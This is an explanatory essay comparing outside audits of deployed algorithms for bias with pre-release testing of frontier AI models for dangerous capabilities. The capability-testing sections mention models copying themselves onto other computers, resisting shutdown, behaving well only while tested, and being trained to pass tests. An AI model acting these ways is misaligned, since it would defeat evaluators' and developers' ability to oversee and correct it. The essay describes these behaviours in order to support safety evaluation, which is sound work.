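# Algorithmic Accountability Audits and Dangerous Capability Testing: Two Traditions of Evaluating AI

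## What audits and capability tests are, and where they came from

Algorithm auditing and dangerous capability testing are two ways of finding out what harm an AI system does or could do, and two largely separate groups of people practise them. In a typical audit, a researcher with no ties to a hiring website sends it pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex, then counts how often the site's software ranks the woman lower. Employers already rely on the software, and its owner need not know about the audit. A capability test usually comes earlier and needs the developer's cooperation. Some weeks before a new model's release, a specialist team with early access has the model try to break into practice computer networks and records how far it gets. The team wants to know what harm a criminal could do with the model, or what harm the model might do by itself.

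The hiring check belongs to the accountability tradition, which has roots in research on discrimination by algorithms. Its members audit systems to hold their makers and users responsible for harm. The network test belongs to the capability-testing tradition, which has been prominent since 2023. Its members test advanced models for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm.

### Audits, evaluations and who carries them out

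An evaluation is any structured attempt to measure what a system does or can do. An algorithmic audit is an evaluation of an algorithmic system against a stated standard, or for a stated harm. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that in practice almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit, including simple accuracy tests and attempts at reverse engineering. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations in or near the auditing field and still concluded that audits "remain poorly defined". This makes it hard to check a company's claim that its product has passed one.

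A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable extreme harm, such as a serious cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. These evaluations usually test frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

Some capability testers avoid the word "audit". METR, a nonprofit that tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude when it was called ARC Evals, later wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, that it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that no one had formally committed to letting the results affect a release. On this view, an audit needs some power or obligation attached to the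 measurement. This standard is demanding, because even a journalist who examines a system from outside and can publish everything has no promise that anyone will act on the findings.

Audits are usually classified by who conducts them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, describes three types. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff review its tools. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, such as PwC or Deloitte. In a third-party audit, the reviewers are journalists, academics or campaigners who have no contract with the company. The institute's examples of this type include *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software.

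Capability testers often use "third-party" for any outside organization, including one that works by agreement with the developer. METR, for example, is hard to classify as either a hired contractor or an outsider with no ties to developers. It reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models and has signed confidentiality terms.

Evaluators also differ in how much of a system they can see. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings, such as the program code or the numerical parameters of a trained model. Most outside auditors have to work with black-box access. Northeastern University's *Towards Methodologies and Tools for Conducting Algorithm Audits*, a project on hiring sites, online markets and financial services, starts from the fact that most of the algorithms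 that worry people are proprietary.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

The accountability tradition's method comes from studies of human discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document how Black residents fared in their towns. Civil rights had little statutory protection at the time, so these groups relied on persuasion, for which they needed facts. Residents often collected the data themselves, in "community self-surveys".

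Large-scale paired testing began in the 1970s, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored audits of the housing market across the country. Researchers matched testers of different races on age, appearance and other traits, and sent them to ask about housing as ordinary applicants would. If landlords repeatedly treated the white tester better, race was the most likely explanation. The audits showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers and influenced federal policy.

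A weakness of the design is that two people never differ in race alone. One may be more charming, and a tester who expects to be rejected may help cause the rejection. Researchers therefore moved towards correspondence studies, in which the applicants exist only on paper. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each and varied the names to suggest a Black or a white applicant. The résumés with white-sounding names received markedly more callbacks.

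Paper applicants cannot attend interviews, so studies that use them stop at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed the process as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback, so a study that stops there understates the total.

Both designs depend on deception. Employers and landlords do not consent, and they spend time on applicants who do not exist. Social scientists have generally accepted this because the risk to each participant is small and the evidence is hard to get otherwise. Courts have accepted it too, as *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes in its history of the method.

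Researchers soon began auditing software. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for people's names and recorded the ads that Google showed beside the results. The ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of course slides from Penn HCI.

A year later, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) turned such one-off investigations into a general proposal. It began with SABRE, the American Airlines system that travel agents across the United States used to book flights. American had arranged the search results to favour its own flights, and its president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring booking systems to disclose their criteria for ranking flights to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues wanted comparable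 public scrutiny of internet platforms, which had no regulator to compel disclosure, and they set out five audit designs.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and its behaviour depends on data that the code does not contain |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what the platform showed them, or collects their search records | Without an experiment, causes are hard to separate; memories are unreliable |
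| Scraping audit | Sends the platform repeated automated queries | Terms of service, and possibly criminal law, forbid it |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with different traits | The same legal risk, plus false data fed into the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits many people to act as testers | Cost |

A code audit needs white-box access and a sock puppet audit needs only black-box access, but Sandvig and colleagues did not assume that more access is always better. They pointed out that no disclosed algorithm will contain a line explicitly calling for illegal discrimination. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Some of them resorted to feeding it data and watching the output, which is roughly how a paired test works. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced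 design was the most promising, largely because people who use a website as themselves are much less likely to break the law than someone who runs a script to do the same thing.

They also saw that auditing algorithms would be politically different from auditing housing. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An algorithm audit usually examines one large company, which can fight back. They expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting more than survey research.

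The most famous early example was investigative reporting. COMPAS, a risk score sold by a company then called Northpointe, estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again, and judges consult it. The score draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the company would not disclose its specific calculations. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, worked around this by using records rather than testers or fake inputs. They compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what each person did over the following two years.

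ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* puts the first disparity at about two to one, although the overall error rate was roughly equal for both groups. Northpointe disputed the finding of bias, arguing, in ProPublica's summary, that the score was unbiased because it was right about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate.

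Both sides could be correct about the numbers, because they were measuring different things. Suppose there are two hypothetical groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The software labels 50 people in A and 20 in B as high risk, and in each group 60% of those labeled will reoffend. By that measure, it treats the groups alike. But it also labels 20 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%, compared with 8 of 80 in B, or 10%. When groups reoffend at different rates and the score is imperfect, equality on one measure tends to produce inequality on another, so someone has to choose which measure counts as fair.

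*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error in ProPublica's data that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial disparity that made the story famous remained. An outsider could find the error only because ProPublica had released its data.

By then the research had a conference, FAT* (2018), held at New York University's law school. It was launched by the organizers of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which had run for about four years, together with others. More than 450 people were expected from computer science, law, the social sciences and government. The organizers renamed it FAccT straight after the 2020 meeting, according to ACM FAccT's *2019 Committees*.

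### From research on AI risk to capability tests

Capability testing grew out of concern about AI systems that did not yet exist. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the wider field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI system much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned part of that concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of success its designers give it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gave the field much of its influence and many of its priorities.

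None of this required testing a commercial product. That changed when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, started a team called ARC Evals to examine the strongest language models for signs of danger. The team counts 2023 as its first full year. According to METR's own listing, ARC published its first account of evaluating GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023. OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version the company later released.

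ARC Evals concentrated on whether a model could acquire money or computing power, copy itself, and cope with unfamiliar obstacles. It called this combination "autonomous replication and adaptation" and focused on it because a system able to do all of these things might be very difficult to switch off. It presented its first public report as a pilot for the tests that safe development would need.

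Proposals to make such tests routine followed within months. A 2023 paper on extreme risks, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, made a general case for them. That September, ARC Evals published the outline of a "responsible scaling policy", under which a developer measures what its models can do and strengthens its safeguards as those capabilities increase. A charity's summary of the approach, reproduced by the aggregator Longterm Wiki, has two steps: finding out before release whether a system is capable of catastrophic acts and, if it is, demanding strong guarantees that it will not commit them.

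ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *Updates* list pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September. METR now also studies whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice.

### Who belongs to each community

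University researchers in computer science, law and the social sciences make up much of the accountability tradition, alongside journalists, civil-rights groups and a growing number of commercial auditors. The researchers publish mainly at FAccT and at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, sponsors FAccT, and Wikipedia's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* lists DeepMind among the conference's corporate sponsors in earlier years. Foundations also provide funding. The AI Now Institute received $2 million from a MacArthur Foundation initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round*.

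Capability testers work at nonprofits such as METR and RAND, inside AI companies, and in government. The philanthropic fund Founders Pledge singles out two public bodies that test models, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Philanthropy pays for most of the nonprofit work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND on dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million more in commitments over six months. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, depends heavily on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, and its *Funders* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million. These figures can't be fairly compared with funding for accountability research, because university salaries cover much of that work and don't appear in lists of grants.

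The two groups also publish differently. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) drew their sample of ethics papers from two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to safety, and new safety work often appears first as a preprint or blog post, so they also included preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

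The two groups of researchers overlap more than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their vocabulary, and 9.5% used terms from both safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% had work touching both. But 83.1% of co-authorship ties linked people in the same category. Sorting by keywords is imprecise, and both fields are far broader than audits and capability tests, so the percentages describe the wider fields better than they describe these two traditions.

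Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 3,555 papers by what they discuss and found 95.4% disengaged from the other field. That number sounds worse than it is, because a paper on face recognition counts as disengaged if it never mentions extinction, and most papers in any discipline don't discuss neighboring disciplines. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side.

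## The case for auditing deployed systems from outside

The accountability tradition argues for auditing deployed systems because harm occurs when they are used. Face-analysis software, for example, can harm people only once an organization such as a police force or an employer uses it, and the damage depends on whose faces it analyzes and what happens to people as a result. Companies have little reason to look for problems at that stage, and outsiders who find them can't order a repair. Supporters of outside audits therefore want independent people to look for problems, and publicity or law to make companies respond.

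In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on companies alone to find these problems. They accept that internal audits are useful to a company's staff, but such audits mostly address the concerns of regulators and customers, because those groups can cost the company money. A firm that makes policing software attends to the police departments that buy it, while the residents whom the police watch may want something quite different. Employees who find a problem may also struggle to publish it. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which in their account dismissed researchers and blocked their criticism of large language models shortly before those models became central to its products.

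### How an average hides a failure

The tradition's best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold the products it tested to developers for use in other software. None of the three companies reported in its documentation how accurate its product was on standard test sets.

Those test sets would not have helped much anyway. People with lighter skin made up 86.2% of Adience, a commonly used collection of face images, and 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government had released specifically to provide geographic diversity. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on many of them and still score well.

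Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries whose populations are towards the dark or light end of the range of human skin colour. The test was an easy one because politicians face the camera and hold still for official portraits.

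They sorted the faces by skin type instead of race, because people of one race vary widely in appearance and racial categories differ between countries. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist settled the final grades. They combined the three lighter grades into one group and the three darker grades into another, then divided each group by sex to make four subgroups. Darker-skinned women were now 21.3% of the total.

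The tests took place in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The study became famous for two error rates: 34.7% for darker-skinned women, from IBM's product, and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, from Face++'s. Each is the highest rate for that group across the three products. The comparison is still fair to IBM, whose own product had a gap of 34.4 percentage points between the two groups.

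The Face++ row shows why the researchers combined sex and skin type. The product misclassified 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people. It was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men, though anyone who saw only those two figures would expect it to do badly on them. Its problem was with darker-skinned women, which separate results for sex and skin type would have obscured.

An overall average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a company tests a product on 1,000 people, and it misclassifies 35% of a group of 100 and 2% of the other 900. That makes 35 plus 18 errors, or 5.3% of everyone tested, so the company can truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 95%. At the same error rates, the overall accuracy would be even higher if the group were a smaller share of the people tested.

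The overall error rate depends heavily on the choice of test set. In IJB-A, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men, the group on which IBM's product almost never failed. With the same error rate for each of the four groups, the product's overall error rate on IJB-A would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

Photography may have explained the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. In that set, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The check is useful, but the set contained only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

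The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, clothing or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data. The researchers could not examine that data, so they could show that the products failed but could only guess why.

### What happened after researchers named the companies

In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent all three companies a draft that did not name them, and in February 2018 they published the results with the companies' names. Security researchers similarly tell a company about software flaws privately and allow some time for a repair before publishing.

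In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies had not helped one group by making the products less accurate for the others. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled worst and best.

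| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

This comparison falls well short of a controlled experiment on the effect of publicity, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's gap might have been 50 points then, in which case it was improving quickly without any publicity. The researchers also didn't assign companies to the two groups at random. They added Amazon because police forces were using its product, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study. With only five companies, one unusual case could change the result.

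The companies' own statements are better evidence of cause. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, so it is hard to believe that the audit had no effect. It is less clear how much of that effect came from publicity. IBM had new results ready when Buolamwini presented the study in February 2018, so it had probably started work before the press named it, and the private warning may have produced part of the effect.

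In the second audit, Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97% for IBM's software on darker-skinned women, whereas IBM reported 3.46% on its own version of the test. IBM counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Neither figure is false, but a customer whose application uses every answer will see an error rate much closer to 16.97%.

The repairs covered the narrow task of guessing someone's sex from a photograph. Police usually want to know something different, whether two photographs show the same person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 face-recognition algorithms, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST had been testing vendors' products for years, but according to Raji and colleagues,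 it did not measure these differences in its regular tests until after *Gender Shades*.

Better accuracy can also bring new harms. IBM responded to the criticism by assembling a more diverse collection of faces, but it took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without giving the people in them a chance to consent. Software that recognizes everyone equally well is also more effective for surveillance, so many in the tradition wanted limits on police use as well as better products. They got some in June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to supply the police until Congress had passed a law. The audits had helped bring about these decisions, but the preceding weeks of mass protest over racial injustice were surely the more immediate cause.

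### Why a health algorithm ranked Black patients too low

With more access, researchers could explain a disparity as well as detect it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that picks patients for programs offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so the hospitals and insurers that run these programs use the software to score each patient. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States every year. In the health system they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and others above the 55th percentile went to their doctor for a decision.

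The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. As in the COMPAS dispute, the researchers had to choose a measure of fairness. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, because the program was meant to find people with the greatest health needs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so they had to be in worse health to get the same help. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

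This happened because the developers trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost, although they wanted to find the patients with the greatest need. Sicker people generally need more treatment, which raises their costs, but cost also depends on how much treatment people manage to get. If two patients are equally ill, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't take time off work to go, the first costs more and the software gives her a higher score.

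In the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average, yet their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more trips to the emergency room. An algorithm could therefore predict spending accurately for both groups and still rank Black patients too low on need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later study of the same problem, treats it as a well-known case of "label bias", in which an algorithm learns to predict a skewed stand-in for the outcome that matters. A vendor that checked its product only against spending could not have detected this bias.

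Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had an unusual combination of data: the algorithm's inputs, what its developers had trained it to predict, its scores, and the patients' later health records. ProPublica's reporters had scores and outcomes for COMPAS but not the company's calculations. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that an outsider with only scores and outcomes can document a disparity but can only guess at the mechanism. Their own access depended on the cooperation of a large hospital that used the software. Few auditors have such a partner, and job applicants and tenants don't have one.

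Knowing the cause made the repair fairly simple. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding in more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the figure as 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

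This case doesn't fit the argument for naming companies especially well. The researchers described the product only as a widely used algorithm, took their results to its maker and got its cooperation. Perhaps the prospect of publication in *Science* made the company take the results more seriously. But publicity seems less essential here than in *Gender Shades*, and access seems more essential.

### Rules for a permanent system of outside audits

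Both projects depended on luck, because Microsoft, IBM and Face++ happened to sell their software in a form that anyone could test, and a hospital happened to be willing to help. Raji and colleagues wanted an arrangement that didn't, so they studied how finance, medicine, environmental protection and other fields organize their audits. They use "third-party audit" only when someone engages an independent body, which can be a government inspector, to check a product, usually against a set standard. They use "external oversight" for investigations that journalists and academics begin on their own initiative.

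Raji and colleagues first propose a national incident reporting system to help regulators decide which algorithms to audit first, similar to the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to collect reports of drug side effects. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that this works. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, have predicted how those homes performed at later inspections. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to call a city hotline about a broken street, and a system that follows complaints would neglect them too. Raji and colleagues would therefore have the agency actively seek reports from such groups.

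People also can't report an algorithm they don't know about. Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who published a survey of the auditing field the same year, recommend a duty to notify anyone subject to an algorithmic decision.

The next problem, and the one where evidence from other industries is strongest, is who carries out the audit and who pays. A two-year randomized trial of environmental audits found that auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the factory did. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were easier on suppliers they had visited before. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator to select the auditors, or a common fund to pay them. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed. The board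 could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they check.

The same proposal includes accreditation for auditors. In every surveyed system where a company picks and pays its own third-party auditor, an official body must first accredit the auditor. AI auditing had no such requirement in 2022. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit of its product, the auditor reviewed the documentation for only one assessment, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. The New York City Council's proposal for hiring software required an "independent auditor" but did not specify who would choose the auditor.

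Auditors also need protected access. Nursing home inspectors may enter the building, and financial auditors may read the accounts. Every audit system in the survey gave auditors some right to see confidential information. People who examine AI products from outside generally have no such right, and several have received legal threats for collecting data without permission. Raji and colleagues count legal immunity, as well as access, among the protections an audit system can grant.

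Finally, audits need rules about what happens afterward. Many of the audit systems they surveyed require the auditor to publish the results or recommend changes. Without such rules, a company can ignore a bad result and advertise a good one. The face-recognition company Clearview AI boasted of being "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. At the time, it faced legal action in several places over how it had obtained its pictures of people's faces, which an accuracy test doesn't assess.

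Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and faces few consequences. These weaknesses are worth checking for in any auditing law.

Lessons from factories and nursing homes may not apply to software. An inspector of car emissions measures a few gases against a legal limit, but most algorithms have no comparable limit. Raji and colleagues therefore propose that auditors ask narrow legal questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. This gives the auditor a definite task, while an audit of whether the platform is biased may never end. However, the narrower audit will ignore any harm the law doesn't cover.

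Costanza-Chock and colleagues propose similar reforms. They would require independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of the main findings, and would consider accrediting auditors. They also want the people most likely to suffer harm to take part in the audits. The Nexus' *Algorithmic Justice League audits the auditors* quotes the survey's finding that 65% of auditors thought it important to analyse real-world harm and 41% thought it important to include the people at risk, but that auditors rarely did either. If so, much commercial auditing lacks the features that supporters use to justify it.

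### Harms that nobody suspects or that have already happened

A common objection is that outside audits can find only what someone already suspects. *Gender Shades* is open to this criticism because earlier studies had pointed to problems with women and with darker skin, and Buolamwini and Gebru designed their test around those problems. If the products had also failed on older people, the results would not have shown it, because nobody had recorded the politicians' ages. The test also used only two labels for sex, so it could not measure how the software treated transgender people.

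Incident reports would reveal some harms that researchers hadn't thought of, but only those that people can notice. A Black patient who didn't get a place in the care program had no way of knowing that a healthier white patient did, and may never have heard of the program. No complaint line would have uncovered that disparity, which researchers found by comparing thousands of records. For hidden harms of this kind, access to data is a better remedy than a reporting system, though somebody still has to decide to compare Black and white patients.

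The second part of the objection, that an audit of a deployed system comes after the damage, is true of many audits but isn't inherent in the method. Buolamwini and Gebru's test needed only photographs, and Microsoft could have run it before its first sale. Obermeyer's team used records from 2013 to 2015, and a vendor with comparable records could make the same comparison before release. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer asked manufacturers to carry out basic audits "before their product touches a real patient".

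Others in the tradition want an outside body to do the early checking. The Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy organization Buolamwini founded, publishes a proposal by her and three colleagues for a federal office for face recognition, modeled on the FDA. Raji and colleagues also cite the FDA's premarket examination of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit.

Some harms arise only when a system is in use. The health algorithm left the cases below its top 3% to doctors, and no test of the software alone could predict which patients they would choose. Finding out requires observing the doctors' decisions, and by then a few patients may have lost out. This is tolerable when the hospital can correct the software and help the next patients, but it would be a terrible way to discover that a system could help someone start an epidemic. No part of these audits was designed to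 detect that ability in advance.

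## The case for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

Capability testers worry about harms so large that society must prevent even the first case. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) therefore called on developers to test their models before release for abilities that could cause such harm. Their colleagues on the paper included Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. By "extreme" they meant tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a political disruption such as a war between states.

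Supporters of testing before release argue that developers have to test because general-purpose models acquire abilities that nobody designed. A developer trains a language model mainly to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, and the model picks up skills such as translation and programming as by-products. It could pick up skill at breaking into computers the same way. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that some skills, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, had improved quite suddenly as models grew, though they acknowledged that other researchers dispute this. The argument for testing doesn't depend on sudden improvement, because a model can also have abilities that nobody has found yet. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems much better when they got it to reason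 step by step.

General-purpose models are hard to regulate by their use. Hiring software has one purpose, so an auditor knows what to check. But a company might use a general-purpose model in a harmless customer-service product, and a customer might still get help with a weapon from it.

Models have to be tested before release because a released model is hard to take back. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites. A month later, Stanford researchers turned LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. A company can more easily withdraw a model that stays on its own servers, but competitors soon build something similar. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models with freely downloadable parameters lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best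 models on cyber tasks, and its later tests found a smaller gap. Testing the best models early gives defenders roughly that much warning before freely downloadable models have the same capabilities.

However, developers have learned much of what they know about their models by releasing them. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought that some of a model's abilities could be discovered only by releasing it to a million people. No test team can match that scale. Shevlane and colleagues accept the point and propose gradual release, in which a developer widens access as evidence of safety accumulates and keeps testing afterwards. Testing before release then only has to catch abilities so dangerous that even a single misuse would be unacceptable.

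### What the tests look for and which decisions they inform

Shevlane and colleagues propose two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do, for example whether it can carry out cyberattacks, deceive or manipulate people, help with weapons, make long-term plans, build other AI systems, or escape onto other computers and earn money to keep running there. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being switched off.

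"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicts that alignment will be harder to test than dangerous capabilities. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being switched off is weak evidence of how it would act if it could prevent the shutdown. A model that recognizes a test might also behave well only until the test ends. The paper therefore suggests the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

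The results are supposed to inform four kinds of decision.

| Decision | What a developer could do after a worrying result |
|---|---|
| Training | Postpone or pause the training run, change the data or methods, or train a smaller model |
| Deployment | Withhold the model, or release it to fewer people with stronger safeguards |
| Transparency | Report the result to other developers, regulators, outside researchers or the public |
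| Security | Isolate the model from other systems, monitor it closely and protect it from theft |

Testing should begin at the training stage because a dangerous model can cause harm before its release. Someone could steal it, or the developer's own engineers could use it to write code and unknowingly accept subtle flaws. Shevlane and colleagues propose testing smaller models before a large training run, then testing the new model at intervals during training.

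Capability testers worry about models that perform harmful tasks well, so their tests leave out the harm a model causes by doing an important job badly. That is most of the harm that audits of face analysis and health software found. A model could pass every capability test and still rank sick Black patients too low.

The tests carry risks. Published results could encourage a government to start a weapons programme, and a criminal could train another model on the test questions. A developer could also train its model to pass, as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep some tests private.

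### How a test works, from threat model to decision

A test begins with a threat model, a specific account of who might cause the harm and how. For one set of cyber tests, AISI assumed that an attacker already had access to a small company's network and wanted to use an AI system to take it over. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the model could have got into the network.

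Testers then turn the threat model into tasks that a model can attempt safely. AISI used short puzzles at first, but each tested only one skill, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines. It therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes this range, "The Last Ones", as simulating a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours.

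The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model can give. Testers have to try hard because a criminal will. They give the model tools, try different instructions and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. Ideally they also test a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares models on dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, but o1's accuracy was at least 70% and Claude's was 55%. Refusal rates alone would have made the two look about equally dangerous.

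Test results also depend on how much computing testers allow, which they usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, testers limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that they could compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

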